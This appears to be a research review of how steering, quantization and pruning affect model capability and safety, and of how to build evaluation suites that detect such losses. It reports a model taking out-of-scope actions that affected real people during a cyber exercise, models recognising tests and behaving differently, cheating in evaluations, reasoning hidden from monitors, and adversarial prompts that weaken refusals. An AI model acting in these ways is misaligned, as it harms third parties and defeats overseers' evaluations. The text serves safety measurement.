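*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of steering methods. It covers 23 methods, including four prompting or fine-tuning baselines, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method was meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question. The paper evaluates them with SteerScope, a set of 15 metrics. One metric scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on language, ability and safety, and the other three cover new languages and the training examples. The composite side effect is the average loss on the eleven side-effect metrics, each as a share of its range, so 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a metric's range.

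Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects. One of the best methods, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12. No steering method expressed the concept more clearly than a written prompt without also having larger side effects. This held for more than 99 percent of a million random weightings of the eleven metrics, and for about 90 percent when a few metrics got most of the weight. In a separate test with English prompts, A-PSR raised the larger model's concept score more than the prompt did (1.41 points versus 1.08), but it also lowered the relevance of the answers more (0.20 points versus 0.04 on a two-point scale).

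Yang and colleagues plot MMLU and MATH scores separately for every method and strength, but neither plot can show a loss on hard problems. The software reads MMLU answers from the option probabilities, so the model writes nothing. On MATH, the model writes up to 1,024 tokens, but every problem is from level 1, the easiest of five. Weak steering sometimes raised the smaller model's MMLU score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The ranking of methods by damage also varied more between metrics for the smaller model. Yang and colleagues suggest that floor effects may be the reason, because a model that already fails the harder examples can't score any lower on them.

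### What a one-token test can miss

On a multiple-choice item scored this way, the software reads the probabilities once, at the end of the prompt, so an edit that applies only to the model's own output never acts on the item. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) describes an edit that starts only after 256 tokens of output. A one-token MMLU test would show exactly no change, however much the edit harmed long solutions. If the edit also covers the prompt, the test can detect damage to the model's knowledge or its reading of the question, but it still can't show what happens when a steered model writes thousands of tokens and builds on its own text.

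In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) show that an edit can help at one token and interfere with later ones. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that raise mathematics scores. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last-layer vector worked largely by making the model begin with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most probable token. Sinii and colleagues think the vector did worse because it kept disturbing later steps.

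Repeated edits don't necessarily build up, though. Vitenko recomputed 789 steered answers with and without the edit to see how much the edits stored in the cache affected later tokens. For 99.1 percent of those tokens, the probability changed by less than a fifth.

Some researchers test steering on easy questions because those are the questions on which they want shorter reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering shortened reasoning on MMLU and on level 1 of MATH-500 while performance held. This supports shortening reasoning on easy questions, but it is not evidence about level 5, the hardest level of MATH-500.

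### When MMLU itself falls

Multiple-choice tests do detect some damage. Llama scored 82.2 percent on MMLU before steering, and adding the honesty vector to every token lowered its score by about 13 points. Herbster and colleagues designed two gentler methods that measure how far each token's activation lies along the honesty direction and change only the tokens below a boundary. One of them, StTP, moves these tokens to a fixed target on the honest side. StTP should have left ordinary exam questions alone, but it lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, to 65.8 percent.

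The cause was the boundary's position. In Llama, the activations for neutral text such as exam questions lie around or below it, so the program "corrected" tokens that weren't dishonest. The other method, StMP, moves a token by 2α times its distance below the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0, StTP's target is at 5 and a neutral token lies at −0.1. StTP moves the token by 5.1, while StMP with α = 4 moves it by 0.8. With StMP, the MMLU score was 78.9, but honesty rose only to 62, compared with 77 for StTP. StTP didn't harm capabilities in Qwen3.6-27B, so the problem depends on where a particular model's activations for neutral text lie.

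With StMP, the score fell from 82.2 to 78.9 percent, a loss of 0.21 in log-odds, though Herbster and colleagues describe the method as preserving capability. If that loss were uniform across items, the model's success rate on an item it had solved half the time would fall to about 45 percent. Their capability tests were MMLU and two sets of chat questions, so we don't know whether this happened.

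### Steering only when the model is likely to fail

An edit meant to improve reasoning can correct some wrong answers and break some right ones. Suppose it fixes 20 percent of the failures and breaks 10 percent of the successes. On 100 hard problems of which the model solves 50, it fixes 10 and breaks 5. On 100 easy problems of which the model solves 95, it fixes 1 and breaks 9 or 10. The edit therefore raises the score on the hard test and lowers it on the easy one, which is the reverse of what people usually fear.

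In early experiments for *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that steering made some right answers wrong, so they added a check that decides when to steer. Their method, AdaRAS, compares neuron activity in right and wrong attempts at the same problems. It selects neurons whose average activity is positive in one group and negative in the other, and pushes about 50 of them towards the values seen in right attempts. Before the model starts to answer, a classifier uses the model's activations on the prompt to predict whether it will fail, and AdaRAS steers only if the prediction is failure. Given one problem that the model fails and one that it solves, the classifier rates the failed one as more likely to fail about 83 percent of the time.

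| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.8% | 40.9% |
| Random neurons | 34.8% | 27.3% |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 56.5% | 45.5% |
| AdaRAS with the gate | 60.9% | 54.5% |

These percentages come from test sets of 23 and 22 problems, so with the gate, the model solved one more problem on the first and two more on the second. The evidence for steering itself is better. On a larger AIME set of 150 problems, AdaRAS raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 68.7 to 76.7 percent. Measured in log-odds, the gain was largest on AIME, the hardest of the three tests, at 0.40, compared with 0.14 on MATH-500 and 0.20 on GSM8K.

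*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) also reports an improvement without a gate. The researchers found a direction that tracks how difficult people judge a problem to be. Steering a small Qwen mathematics model towards "easier" raised its accuracy on MATH-500, and steering towards "harder" lowered it.

### Results split by difficulty

Few steering studies report results by difficulty. Vitenko does, for an edit that makes Qwen3 models express less doubt about their work and so write less. The edit adds a direction to the model's activations at paragraph breaks. To find this direction, Vitenko took 35 points in one reasoning trace where the model was about to question its work. A companion model described the activation at each point in words, and Vitenko changed the part of each description that predicted what came next, so that it predicted the solution would continue. A second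 companion model turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the average difference between the two sets gave the direction.

On MATH-500, the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 31 percent less, and its score fell by 3.05 points on average. The losses from difficulty level 1 to level 5 were 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points. Some of that rise would appear even if steering harmed every level equally, because scores on the easier levels have less room to fall. Steering with random vectors of the same magnitude did not lower the score.

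Vitenko also tested four model sizes on 400 other MATH questions and on 128 competition problems, with the strength tuned for each model:

| Model | MATH questions | Competition problems | Log-odds lost, MATH | Log-odds lost, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 90.2% → 88.1% | 50.0% → 43.0% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 8B | 97.8% → 97.7% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 30B | 99.0% → 98.4% | 76.6% → 71.2% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
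| 235B | 99.2% → 98.4% | 83.4% → 77.8% | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Testing the largest model only on the MATH questions would have shown a loss of 0.8 points and missed a loss of 5.6 points on competition problems. Yet its failure rate on the MATH questions doubled, from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. In log-odds, the two larger models lost no more on the competition problems than on the MATH questions, so the results don't show damage concentrated on hard problems. The estimates near the ceiling are very imprecise, and the largest model's loss on the MATH questions could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0.

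On GSM8K, by contrast, the clear loss was on the easier questions. On 997 questions that the smallest model had solved in all four earlier attempts, steering lowered accuracy by 1.0 point (95 percent interval 0.6 to 1.5) from a baseline of 99.1 percent. On the other 322, where the baseline was 63.3 percent, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points (interval from a loss of 2.3 to a gain of 1.9), although the model wrote only half as much. A prompt asking for concise solutions raised accuracy on these 322 questions by 2.6 points. Unlike many competition problems, they seem to be hard for reasons that longer reasoning doesn't fix.

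Vitenko suspects that the losses on competition problems come from removing checks that would have caught mistakes, but the experiments can't rule out other effects. At full steering strength, for instance, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its attempts at these problems. A classifier could predict fairly well which paragraph breaks came before a useful check, but two gated versions of the method that tried to spare such checks gave no better balance between accuracy and length.

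### The missing experiment

Vitenko's edit shortens reasoning on purpose, so it can't show what an honesty or tone vector does to a long derivation. Herbster and colleagues tested such vectors, but not on hard mathematics. The models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026, partly because steering requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the leading closed models.

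To test this directly, researchers would run a recent open-weight reasoning model without steering, dozens of times on each of several hundred problems that range from easy to barely solvable. They would use half the runs to sort the problems by pass rate and the other half as the baseline. Using the same runs for both would make the hardest group look better after any change, because some problems land there through bad luck. They would then steer the model towards something unrelated to mathematics, such as honesty, and repeat the runs at several strengths. For comparison, they would also test random vectors of the same length and a written prompt that raises honesty by the same amount.

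If steering lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount at every pass rate, it would have weakened the model generally. If the log-odds fell more on problems the model rarely solves, and random vectors did not cause a similar fall, that would suggest that the honesty direction harms performance mainly on hard problems. Comparing problems with equal pass rates but different solution lengths would show whether length or difficulty was responsible. Running MMLU at the same steering strengths would show how much of the loss the usual check detects.

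## Can reasoning about safety get worse while safety scores hold?

### Easy and hard safety items

Interventions can also change how a model responds when someone asks it to do harm, or when it could do harm while carrying out a legitimate task. Developers measure this with safety benchmarks, which have both easy and hard items.

A plainly harmful request, such as one for a threatening letter to a neighbour, is an easy test item. The right response is clear from the request alone, and the model usually commits to an answer in its first few words.

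Other items require the model to work out the right response. The user's intent may be ambiguous. A request to locate a phone could come from its owner or a stalker, and the only clue may be a detail three paragraphs earlier. The harm may become visible only after several steps, as when a user asks an agent for a stranger's workplace, then her gym schedule, then her route home. Instructions may conflict. For example, a company's rules may forbid sharing customer records, while a document the agent opens contains an instruction to send them. Late in a long task, an agent may also have to respect a limit on its authorisation that it read hundreds of steps ago, when breaking that limit has become the quickest way to finish.

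A similar case occurred in 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked the company's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while it had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The task was legitimate, so a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would not have covered this failure.

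Models score near the maximum on easy safety items because developers train them heavily to refuse plainly harmful requests. Suppose a model responds correctly to 99.5 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones, and an intervention lowers its log-odds of a correct response by 0.3 on both. The easy score falls to 99.3 percent and the hard score to 52.6 percent. On 100 items of each kind, we would expect about 0.2 more failures on the easy ones, which nobody would notice, and about 7 more on the hard ones.

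The loss could also be larger on hard items than on easy ones. Small errors can compound over a long task, so an agent that becomes slightly less likely to respect a limit at each step may become much more likely to break it before the end. Cache eviction might also delete the entries that hold the limit. These possibilities are reasons to test hard items, but they don't show that the losses occur.

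### Compressed models that stop refusing

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the common shortcut of checking the quality of a quantized model's text and testing safety only if quality has dropped. The paper cites earlier studies that gave reasons to doubt this shortcut. In several, compression changed a model's trustworthiness while its general usefulness held. In another, an attacker prepared a model so that quantization would cause harmful behaviour.

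The new study covers six models with up to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of these combinations, the main quality score improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows four of the GPTQ copies.

| Model (4-bit GPTQ) | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
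|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score in the table, BERTScore, measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference text. A rise of 8.5 points suggests that the smallest Llama's output changed a good deal, so a steady or rising score is weak evidence that the model was otherwise intact. The safety result is firmer, because although an AI model judged the refusals, all nine cases remained when a stronger one relabelled 11,470 answers.

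Checking the refusal direction in the model's activations would not have revealed the problem either. Researchers find this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In every quantized copy that Kadadekar examined this way, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even where refusals had fallen sharply.

These losses appeared on single requests, the easier kind of safety item, so an ordinary refusal test is enough to find serious damage in small models under harsh quantization. With milder formats that use roughly 5 bits or more per weight, refusals changed by less than 3 points, and only harder items could show whether anything was lost.

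*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a 4-bit model that fully answered a harmful request its 16-bit original had refused. Pruning only 10 to 20 percent of the weights also disrupted refusals, to a degree that varied between models.

Compression can make a model safer if the developer designs it to. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a method that searches step by step for weights to remove. It lowered the share of unsafe answers from 22.8 percent to under 2, while a usefulness score fell from 8.07 to about 7. Removing 3 percent of the weights in a single uniform pass cut the usefulness score to 2.70. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts quantization settings to restore refusals that a model lost during fine-tuning for another purpose. These results show that compression does not always erode safety, but standard compression is not designed to improve it.

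### Steering that weakens refusals

Steering a model towards a harmless trait may unintentionally weaken its refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness. They then gave the models harmful requests, both plainly worded and embedded in adversarial prompts designed to get around refusals. The rate of harmful answers typically changed by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but often rose by more than 30 on adversarial prompts. The extremes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50, so steering sometimes made models safer.

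The effect depended more on how a trait's steering direction aligned with the refusal direction than on what the trait means. Directions pointing away from the refusal direction weakened refusals, and those pointing along it strengthened them. In one adversarial setting, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation in five models, but almost none in the smallest. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity generally predicts steering's side effects poorly, so refusals seem easier to predict than most behaviours.

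Subtracting the known refusal direction from the steering vector is an obvious repair, but it helps only a little. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to remove. Their method replaces the steering vector v with

v − (r · v) r,

rescaled to its original length, where r is a direction of length 1. Training searches for an r that restores refusals of harmful requests, subject to two conditions: the intended steering effect must survive, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers over three steered traits and seven ways of presenting the requests.

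| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of the steering effect on average and also worked against three kinds of adversarial prompt not used in training. The two conditions were necessary, since one model's refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points without them. When the conditions were applied, the correction raised refusals of borderline but harmless requests by at most about 4 points.

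To judge refusals, the training compares only the first four tokens of each answer, where a refusal normally begins. This is a sensible way to repair refusals of single requests, but it gives no assurance about harm that emerges halfway through a task.

Steering changed the rate of mistaken refusals on everyday instructions by at most 2 points, so an operator who tested only those would have noticed little. Testing plainly harmful requests would have revealed little more in the two Qwen models. At the standard strength, harmful answers to these requests rose by 0.6 points in the smaller Qwen, 1.4 in the larger one and 8.0 in Llama. On the adversarial prompts, they rose by an average of 12.1 points in the smaller Qwen, 20.6 in the larger one and 11.5 in Llama.

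Low starting rates could account for this difference. If the unsteered 14-billion-parameter Qwen gave harmful answers to 0.5 percent of plain requests, a rise of 1.4 percentage points would be 1.35 in log-odds, about the same as its rise on the adversarial prompts, from roughly 10 to 31 percent. Steering may therefore have weakened this model about equally on both, with the damage obvious only on the adversarial prompts. If the starting rate was 1 percent, however, the rise on plain requests would be only 0.9 in log-odds.

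A combined score can also hide a safety loss. Yang and colleagues included resistance to misuse, social bias and truthfulness in their comparison of steering methods, but their composite averages eleven metrics. If the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points and nothing else changed, the composite would worsen by only 0.027.

None of these compression and steering studies sorts its safety items by how often the unmodified model handled them correctly. The closest substitute is adversarial prompts, which test resistance to manipulation rather than judgment about ambiguous intent or limits set long ago. It is therefore still unclear whether interventions do the most damage on hard safety items.

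### What a monitor can still read

Many developers have one model monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning trace. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This differs from faithfulness, which means that a trace reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes an overseer doesn't need to establish faithfulness. A trace can leave out a great deal and still reveal that a model is about to cause harm.

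An intervention could leave every safety score unchanged and still make a model harder to oversee. Shortening a model's written reasoning could plausibly do this, because the newest models depend less on what they write. In tests that UK AISI reported in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A developer could cut much of such a model's written reasoning with little effect on its answers, but this would also remove much of what a monitor reads.

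Training can also change how much control a model has over its trace. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase this control. Length penalties are usually applied during reinforcement learning, and distilled students learn from model-written text, so both methods should be checked for this effect. But the OpenAI team describes control over the trace as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. UK AISI also found in tests that models struggle to keep specified content out of traces tens of thousands of words long. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour requires long reasoning.

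The evidence on compression is even less direct. Quantized models often write longer traces, which give a monitor more text but not necessarily more information. Bian and colleagues' length training removed most of a model's expressions of doubt, but counting words doesn't measure how many harmful plans a monitor would miss.

A direct test would run the baseline and the altered model on the same tasks. Some tasks would instruct the model to pursue a hidden but harmless side goal as a stand-in for misbehaviour. One monitor would read the model's actions and reasoning traces, and another only its actions. The evaluator would set each monitor to flag the same small share of runs without a side goal from both models, then compare the share of side-goal runs it caught. A decline in only the trace-reading monitor would mean the traces had become less useful, while a decline in both would mean the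 actions had become harder to interpret too. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent would take about 230 side-goal runs per model, with a one-sided 5 percent test and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a real change of that size).

Developers could publish such comparisons with their other safety results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that they disclose measures of naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift, along with a fifth item that covers outsiders' access to traces and details of the model's architecture. Each of the five has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer.

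### Models that recognise a test

Safety scores are hard to compare if two versions of a model differ in how readily they recognise a test. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, 凤凰网 reports. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, so recognising a test can also affect the results of monitorability tests.

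Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves in 2 percent of the runs where it doesn't. If it recognises 40 percent of tests, its measured failure rate is 1.2 percent. An intervention then raises the failure rate in unrecognised tests to 3 percent, but also raises recognition to 70 percent. The measured rate falls to 0.9 percent, so the model looks safer although its behaviour outside tests has become worse. Compression could cause the opposite error. If it only reduced recognition from 70 to 40 percent, and the failure rate in unrecognised tests stayed at 2 percent, the measured rate would double from 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

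Model versions differ in how often they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audits, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts contained internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026). The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a comparison between versions for this effect.

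Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is a poor solution. If 96 percent of runs mention one, only 12 of 300 would remain, and those might be unusual in other ways. Discarding runs could also remove real failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The report advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model suspects a simulation.

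A better approach is to deliberately vary the cues that a task is a test. The evaluator gives both versions of the model each task in two forms, one realistic and one openly labelled as a test, and measures how much each version's behaviour differs between the forms. If an intervention changes that difference, the evaluator should not assume that a change in the overall safety score reflects a change in safety. Evidence from real use also helps. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026).

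### When failures are rare

Serious failures may be too rare for an ordinary test to reveal. If a model fails in 1 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So 300 runs without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 percent. At the same confidence, n runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such runs.

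Showing that an intervention has raised a rare failure rate takes more. For rates p₁ before and p₂ after, the number of runs each model needs is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The two constants correspond to a one-sided 5 percent test and 80 percent power. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent takes about 6,200 runs per model, with about 6 failures expected before the change and 19 after. With 300 runs per model, there is a 30 percent chance that neither version fails, even though the rate has tripled.

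Using harder items can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The rise in failure rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent is an increase of 1.1 in log-odds. The same increase on items that the baseline gets wrong 10 percent of the time would raise their failure rate to 25 percent, which about 80 runs per model would be enough to detect. But this works only if the same weakness causes both the failures on hard items and the rare failures, and the evaluator has to argue for that separately. The runs should also cover many different items, because repeating ten scenarios 6,200 times would reveal little about how the model handles other scenarios.

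### Building a harder safety set

Each item in such a set should come in a harmful and a harmless version that differ only in the fact that decides the right response. For example, an agent has to delete a folder of old records to free up space. In the harmless version, a note in the project files authorises it to delete that folder. In the harmful version, the note covers a different folder. The model passes only if it deletes the records in the harmless version and stops in the harmful one. A model that always refuses would get every harmful version right but fail every pair, and one that guesses at random would pass a quarter of the pairs.

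Several people should agree on the right response to both versions of an item before it enters the set. Otherwise, the hardest items may be the ones with doubtful labels. Many of the images that pruned classifiers got wrong had this problem.

The set also needs long contexts. The evaluator can place the same authorisation note 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens before the decision and fill the gap with ordinary work. If an intervention lowers the pass rate only at the longest distance, the model can still apply the note's limit but has trouble keeping track of it. This comparison is particularly useful for cache eviction and shortened reasoning, which can remove the model's record of what it read or decided earlier.

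Graders should score the reasoning separately from the outcome. A model may stop because it noticed that the note covers another folder, or merely because the word "delete" appeared. A model that reacts only to the word will fail on items where the word is a poor guide to the right action. Outcomes can also mislead on capability tests, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have solved it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

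A simple scale would give one point for identifying the relevant limit, one for applying it correctly and one for acting on it. The graders should not know which version of the model produced a trace. They should also record missing reasoning separately from bad reasoning, because a model that can solve problems without written reasoning may have taken the limit into account even if the trace omits it.

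## Which items should an evaluation suite contain?

### Sorting a pool by what the baseline can solve

Ready-made benchmarks often contain few items near the limit of the model under test. To find losses there, an evaluator has to build a suite around the baseline model, starting by running it repeatedly on each item in a large pool of candidates.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) screened eleven benchmarks this way before comparing three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 30 items from each benchmark and gave every item to each model ten times. They counted an item as useful if at least one model solved it in 10 to 90 percent of its attempts. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro items qualified, compared with 21 of 30 from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

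The main study tested each model 50 times on each of 900 items. It found 202 cases in which the pass rate on an item fell reliably, by at least 20 points, from one model to another. When only one random attempt per model was compared, 105 of these cases showed no change and 10 looked like improvements.

Twenty attempts per item are enough for a rough sorting into bands:

| Band | Solved out of 20 | Purpose |
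|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19–20 | Catch gross breakage, such as endless repetition |
| Upper frontier | 10–18 | Measure loss where the baseline usually succeeds |
| Lower frontier | 2–9 | Measure loss where the baseline usually fails |
| Nearly unsolved | 0–1 | Check whether rare successes survive |

Most of the budget should go to the two frontier bands, because each attempt there gives more information. The number of attempts needed to detect a small loss in log-odds is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. An item with a pass rate of 1 or 99 percent needs about 25 times as many attempts as one at 50 percent.

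Nearly unsolved items therefore need many attempts each to reveal a change. Suppose 100 of them have an average pass rate of 3 percent, and an intervention lowers their log-odds of being solved by 0.3. With one attempt per item, the expected number of solves falls from 3 to about 2, too small a drop to notice. With 100 attempts per item, it falls from 300 to about 224.

An item that the baseline fails in all 20 attempts could have a true pass rate as high as 14 percent, or it could be impossible for that model. An impossible item can't reveal a loss, so the evaluator should keep an item with no passes only if the baseline solves it in extra attempts or a stronger model solves it. A correct solution also makes a faulty answer key less likely.

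### The selection trap

Suppose a baseline model has a true pass rate of 50 percent on each of 1,000 items. An evaluator runs it once and keeps the 500 or so items it solved, so its recorded score on them is 100 percent. If the unchanged model tries these items again, it will solve about 250. An evaluator who compared an edited model with the recorded score would blame the edit for losing half the items, even if the edit did nothing.

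Sorting items into difficulty bands can cause the same error in both directions. If the baseline attempts each of these 1,000 items three times, it will solve about 125 of them every time and fail another 125 every time. The evaluator might call the first group easy and the second hard, but the unchanged model will score about 50 percent on both when it tries again. It will seem to have become much worse on the "easy" items and much better on the "hard" ones, and this apparent improvement can hide real damage to performance on hard items.

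*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) found that selecting cases by their scores exaggerated losses in public data on coding agents. The agents had attempted each task with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions, usually three times each way. In cases where an agent had scored at least 80 percent without skills, skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On attempts not used to select the cases, the drop was only 0.5 points (95 percent interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1). When Zhang and Long instead selected cases where skills seemed to hurt, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on attempts not used for the selection. The interval for the smaller loss excluded zero, so noise doesn't explain all of the harm.

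The solution is to sort items with one set of attempts and measure the baseline again with a fresh set. The evaluator can check the analysis by randomly swapping the labels "baseline" and "edited" among the attempts at each item and repeating every step, including the selection. Any average loss that remains comes from the method. When Zhang and Long shuffled their labels, three rules for deciding when to use skills seemed to gain 4.5 to 6.5 points, more than the 2 to 3 points they had gained on the real data.

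Fresh attempts remove luck in sampling, but not luck that is fixed in the weights. A model may happen to favour the wrong answer on one item and the right answer on a very similar one, and it will do so on every rerun. Almost any edit to the model could disturb these accidents, so results on items that are unusually hard for the baseline may improve even if the edit hasn't made the model more capable. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a related bias, in which removing items that are easy for one model lowers that model's rank far more than it should.

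Sorting the same items again by another model's pass rates helps expose this problem. The second model should have similar ability. If hard items lose more under both sortings, the baseline's quirks are a less likely explanation. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4 percent when it saw the options without the question. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent on the same items, so items that are hard for one model may be fairly easy for another.

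### Choosing a measure of difficulty

Human difficulty ratings are easy to obtain because many benchmarks already include them, but they are a poor guide to the frontier. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level knowledge test, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.4 scored 64.0 percent on items labelled easy, 69.8 percent on middle items and 53.2 percent on hard ones. In their screening, only 7 of 30 hard items were useful, compared with 13 of 30 from the whole benchmark. A score near 50 percent doesn't guarantee many frontier items, because the model may always solve about half the items and never solve the rest.

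An evaluator can use pass rates to find the items at the limit of a model's ability, but this takes many attempts per item and can't distinguish among items the model always solves. For easy short-answer tasks, an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can favour items where the correct answer is only slightly more probable than the next most likely one, because these tend to fail first when the model is compressed.

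Difficulties fitted to many models' results, as in the Rasch model, are less noisy and are easy to obtain when the results are already public. They rank the items by difficulty, but the evaluator still has to find where the baseline's frontier lies in that ranking. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compared runs by different models on SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark. The difficulty levels kept the same order in every run checked, but pairs of runs disagreed on 21 percent of the tasks on average, mostly because newer models solved tasks that older ones had failed.

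Generated problems let the evaluator set the difficulty directly. For example, a program can write addition problems with two, three or four numbers. Wang and Bagci found that each extra number made addition more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage they tested. The evaluator can increase the number of steps until the baseline solves half the problems, and can generate new problems whenever needed. The evaluator can also build long problems from easier steps, so that long and short problems have the same pass rate and differ mainly in length. But generated problems rarely require the model to choose a method or notice a hidden assumption, so they can't replace real ones.

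### Adaptive and reduced test sets

The quantity p(1 − p) also underlies adaptive testing. In item-response theory, the branch of test design that includes the Rasch model, it is called the Fisher information of an item. According to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), an adaptive test repeatedly chooses the item with the most information at its current estimate of the model's ability, then updates the estimate. The standard error of the ability estimate is

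1 / √(sum of the items' information).

With 100 items, the standard error of a pass rate in log-odds is 0.2 when the rate is 50 percent and 0.71 when it is 98 percent. The most informative items change as a model improves. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that in HellaSwag, a common-sense test, they shift from very easy to very difficult as a model trains.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, compared adaptive and fixed tests on a data-analysis agent at Meta. The full benchmark had 519 questions and took about three hours to run. They fitted their methods to 287 earlier runs and tested them on 287 later ones. With 200 questions, the best adaptive test estimated the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points. The error was 1.79 for random questions and 1.40 for a fixed set chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty.

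She and Lin nevertheless deployed fixed sets, which were simpler to run. Asking the same questions every time also let developers see which answers had changed. That is a strong reason to prefer fixed sets for judging an intervention, because both versions of the model should be tested on the same items.

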